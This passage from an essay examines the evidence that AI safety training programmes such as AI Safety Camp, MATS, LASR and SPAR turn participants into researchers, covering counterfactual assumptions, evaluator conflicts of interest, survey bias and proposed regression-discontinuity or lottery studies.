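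In the same discussion, an author tried to convert the cost into years of research. At $30,000 per convert and ten years of work each, $1 million would buy 333 researcher-years. Another commenter pointed out that the model he was comparing this with discounts future research by 20% a year, because work done sooner is worth more, so ten years count as about four and a half. The author also counted only the half of converts he assumed would become research scientists, which brought the total down to about 75. He noted that a three-year delay before people start would halve it again, so changes in assumptions, with no new data about the camp, cut the estimate by almost 90%.

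### Whether they would have joined anyway

The report has no comparison group. The camp's applicants are already interested in AI safety, and Holton and Yagudin warned that some of those who seemed to change course may not have needed the camp. If 5% of similar people would have made the same change without it, the camp's effect would be 2.9 percentage points instead of 7.9, and a new researcher would cost $21,000 on the small budget and $103,000 on the large one. The real figure is unknown because nobody followed the applicants the camp turned down.

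Publication is also a rough guide to who has become a researcher. A person counts after one paper, even if they then leave the field, and for the count of 21 the paper could be about AI in general. Engineers and policy staff may do useful safety work for years without publishing. It is more reassuring that Holton and Yagudin considered Fabien Roger, by then at Redwood Research, typical of the eight, since he had clearly become a researcher.

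The tracked editions differ from the later ones. The fourth had 32 participants besides its leads, while the ninth had 130, and the camp now relies on many little-known project leads. One reader objected that the camps had been too different to evaluate together. An author replied that this was why he trusted the tracking data more than the survey, since the three tracked editions had a similar format. That makes the figure more reliable for those three editions, but not for the ninth or the eleventh.

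The report has no separate figure for interpretability either, and with eight converts in all, one would probably rest on one or two people.

Ryan Kidd, the director of MATS, argued in his comments on Holton and Yagudin's report that it measured the wrong thing, at least for programmes like his. He said much of MATS's value comes from helping people who would probably have entered the field anyway become competent sooner. He also thought that the field is short of people who can lead research, and that the report should have credited programmes for training them. Linda Linsefors, replying for the camp, said she was very proud that it does this, since some of its leads learn by doing. The cost formula leaves out leads, so it may undervalue this part of the camp, which is the part its critics like least.

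### An evaluator with friends at the camp

AI Safety Camp's organisers paid Arb $10,000 for the assessment, from separate funding. Two of Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had attended the camp and had friends there. According to a note the authors added later, Sam Holton investigated independently, but the two directors and the camp's organisers could comment before publication. The copy on the forum LessWrong discloses only that the organisers commissioned the report, so some readers may not know about the directors' ties to the camp.

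Leech is also part of the data. Holton and Yagudin present him as typical of the respondents who called the camp pivotal, and they mention that he co-founded Arb. Only four or five respondents gave that answer. If he was one of the four counted in the survey's 16.7% rate, leaving him out would lower it to 13%.

When the camp's funding was in doubt, a commenter argued that evaluators very rarely criticise a paying client strongly in public. Linsefors answered that this was a one-off job and Arb would probably get no more money from the camp whatever it found. The commenter thought that people still feel indebted to whoever pays them, and that future clients would be watching. Remmelt Ellen agreed with the commenter, saying that Leech had deliberately let Holton lead but there was still enough reason to read the report with some scepticism. Linsefors said that she and Ellen had wanted to test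 their own beliefs and would not have wanted Arb to hide bad news.

Friendship probably did not bias the raw counts, since Holton and Yagudin published them along with an unflattering rate of 1.6%. It could more easily have affected the judgement that eight of the 21 had plausibly changed course. Arb could have asked two outsiders to read the same career histories and make that judgement independently. Linsefors also mentioned a second report, with interviews of the most successful alumni, but none is known to have appeared.

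### Testimony from alumni

In the comments on AI Safety Camp's funding case, a researcher at Apollo Research wrote that the sixth edition had got them into the field and that no other formal programme could have replaced it. They said five other people at Apollo were also alumni. The camp's €5,000 donor, who also worked at Apollo, thought four of the six people on Apollo's interpretability team had attended.

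Four out of six is a striking share, but it covers only people who succeeded. To judge the camp, one has to start with everyone who attended, as Arb did, and four people are only 1.6% of the 249 alumni in Arb's calculation. Colleagues are also not independent cases. Alumni helped to found Apollo, and people often hire those they already know. These connections may be a real benefit of the camp, but one friendship could account for several of the jobs.

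One alumnus who attended the camp in person said it mainly provided social encouragement and reduced uncertainty, and guessed that perhaps a quarter of the in-person group had needed this. Ariel Gil, whose work on AI standards began as a camp project, thought he would have started working full-time in the field at least a year later without the camp. That extra time is valuable, but Arb's method gives it no value if the person would have started full-time work eventually.

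In its appeal for the 11th edition, AI Safety Camp listed at least 57 positions that alumni had held at 30 organisations, including as founders, interns and a contractor. The first nine editions had about 410 participants, so even if each position had gone to a different person, the list would cover only about 14% of them. The organisers knew the list was incomplete. They also consider positions at OpenAI harmful, so they would not count every listed position as a success.

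They also counted $1.4 million in grants to projects that began at the camp. Two projects received about two-thirds of this, one on policy for high-risk AI and one on whether advanced AI is inherently unsafe. The grants show that some funders thought the work worth continuing, which is useful evidence of its value, but we can't learn much about the typical team from a few large grants.

Several programmes can claim credit for the same person. The camp's list includes two founders of Apollo, one of whom is presumably Marius Hobbhahn, its chief executive and a camp alumnus. But in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a staff member at the funder Coefficient Giving, Hobbhahn says that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", and he doesn't mention the camp among his main influences. Both programmes may have helped him, but if each counts Apollo, adding their totals would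 count it twice.

Coefficient Giving also surveyed 329 people in 2023 who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. It asked them to name the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting any. A quarter named a university group, and six people named MATS. The published table lists influences with at least five mentions, and AI Safety Camp isn't in it. The camp may still have had an effect, since few programmes of its size could expect many mentions in a survey that covered several fields. But its absence is a useful contrast with Apollo, where alumni happen to be concentrated. The survey is also biased, because some respondents came through organisations that run such programmes and knew that a funder of those organisations was asking.

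### LASR's 90% and other claims

LASR Labs says that 90% of alumni from earlier rounds have gone on to work in AI safety or security. The figure comes from a call for applications, which doesn't include the number of alumni, how LASR found out what they were doing, or how long after the programme it checked. "Gone on to work" could include someone who left after a three-month contract. The figure also doesn't show what these people would have done without the programme, and LASR looks for applicants who want to join a technical safety team within a year.

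The cost per new worker depends heavily on how many participants would have entered the field anyway. LASR pays each participant £15,000. If 90% enter the field and none would have done so without LASR, the stipends come to about £16,700 for each new worker. If 70% would have entered anyway, only 20% entered because of LASR, and the stipends come to £75,000 for each of them. Staff, flights and office space would raise both figures.

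In 2024 MATS published survey answers from 72 alumni of its first four programmes, a response rate of 46%. Of those who answered, 78%, or about 56 people, were working on alignment. The share among all of the roughly 157 alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were working on alignment, to 90%, if all of them were. Readers can't calculate this range for LASR because it didn't give a response rate.

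A later analysis of a 2025 survey, done for MATS, treated the results as an upper bound on MATS's impact because successful alumni are more likely to respond. Respondents most often credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills (32 people), followed by a stronger CV (30) and professional connections (24). However, the analysis's summary describes skills as coming up less often than connections and credentials.

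The nearest thing to an evaluation of SPAR is a 2026 review that Kairos calls a shallow retrospective. Kairos found around 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after one of its programmes. A software agent searched for them, and staff then checked each case by hand against what they considered a fairly high bar. The 80 include people from Kairos's other programmes, such as its support for university groups, so SPAR's share is unknown. The number of people Kairos started from is also unknown. Kairos believes it deserves most of the credit for a large fraction of these careers, partly because many of the people had been through no other programme. But someone who started with SPAR might easily have started with AI Safety Camp if SPAR hadn't existed.

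No evaluation of this kind is known for Apart. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programmes, including all four compared here, and found that none had published a comparison group or followed up its rejected applicants. Only two gave the response rate behind their claims. The camp was the only one that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full, although it had far less money than most. Kidd replied that the camp did so because it was struggling to raise funds, and that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail without publishing the results. Both claims may be true, but applicants and small donors can't use the unpublished analysis.

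### Comparing people near the admission line

Most of these programmes reject many applicants, some of whom could serve as a comparison group. Thomas-Walters proposed a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants who scored just above the cut-off with those who scored just below it. The two groups should be similar, since small differences in score are mostly noise. In one set of 60 junior researchers, later changes in a senior researcher's opinion of their promise had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. If many more of the applicants just above the cut-off than just below it are working in AI safety 18 months later, the programme probably caused the difference.

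A programme could do this with old applications by looking up each applicant's job and publications online, so the results wouldn't depend on who answers a survey. Applicants gave their details for admissions, not for a study, so the programme would need their consent or another legal basis. One commenter recommended publishing the definition of success before anyone sees the data, and having the outcomes judged by someone who doesn't know who was admitted.

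The difficulty is finding enough people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share who work in AI safety, a study needs about 95 people in each group. If LASR admits 20 people per round and five of them are close to the admission cutoff, reaching 95 would take 19 rounds. Detecting a rise from 4% to 8%, which is closer to the effect Arb estimated for the camp, would take about 550 people in each group. Thomas-Walters therefore suggested pooling several programmes, which would give a better estimate for the programmes as a whole but hide the differences between them.

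SPAR is big enough to compare the last applicants accepted with the first rejected on its own, without pooling data with other programmes. Kairos reported 6,000 applications for SPAR's latest round and expected to take well over 500 people. Each mentor chooses separately, so applicants have no common score, but SPAR could ask every mentor to name the last person they accepted and the first they would have added. With 137 projects, as in spring 2026, one round would give about 137 pairs, minus those in which another mentor took the runner-up. If SPAR also recorded each applicant's preferred subject, it would have a separate estimate for interpretability after several rounds.

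Even a good study of this kind would measure the effect only on people who barely got in. One commenter who works on a similar programme said it is really run for the best three of its 15 participants, who may achieve more than the other 12 combined. When another commenter made a similar point, Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, which is plausible but untested. People who barely got in are the right group to study if a funder is deciding whether SPAR should take another 50 people, but they may not be if the funder is deciding whether SPAR should exist.

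The rejected applicants will also have gone elsewhere. If half of SPAR's runners-up join AI Safety Camp or MARS instead and do equally well, the measured effect of SPAR will be small, even if all the programmes together make a big difference. The study should record what else people joined. Applicants could then still learn from a small effect that missing one programme does little harm.

Choosing applicants by lottery would give cleaner evidence. Some commenters thought this unfair to the best applicants, and Kidd objected that mentors volunteer their time and want to choose the people they work with. He also worried about wasting that time when advanced AI may be only a few years away. A lottery could meet most of these objections if it covered only the last place on each team and the mentor had already approved both candidates. At AI Safety Camp, 27 projects would give 27 pairs per edition,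 so four editions would be enough to detect the rise from 40% to 60%.

Neither design can show whether the field gained anyone. If a SPAR participant gets a job that an equally good person would otherwise have taken, the participant benefits but the employer is no better off. This may be common now. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026) found that senior people are scarce, and Thomas-Walters cites Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research programmes in 2026. Żurek warns that published evidence on hiring is patchy. But employers know who their second choice was, so Thomas-Walters suggested asking them, at the time of hiring, what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied.
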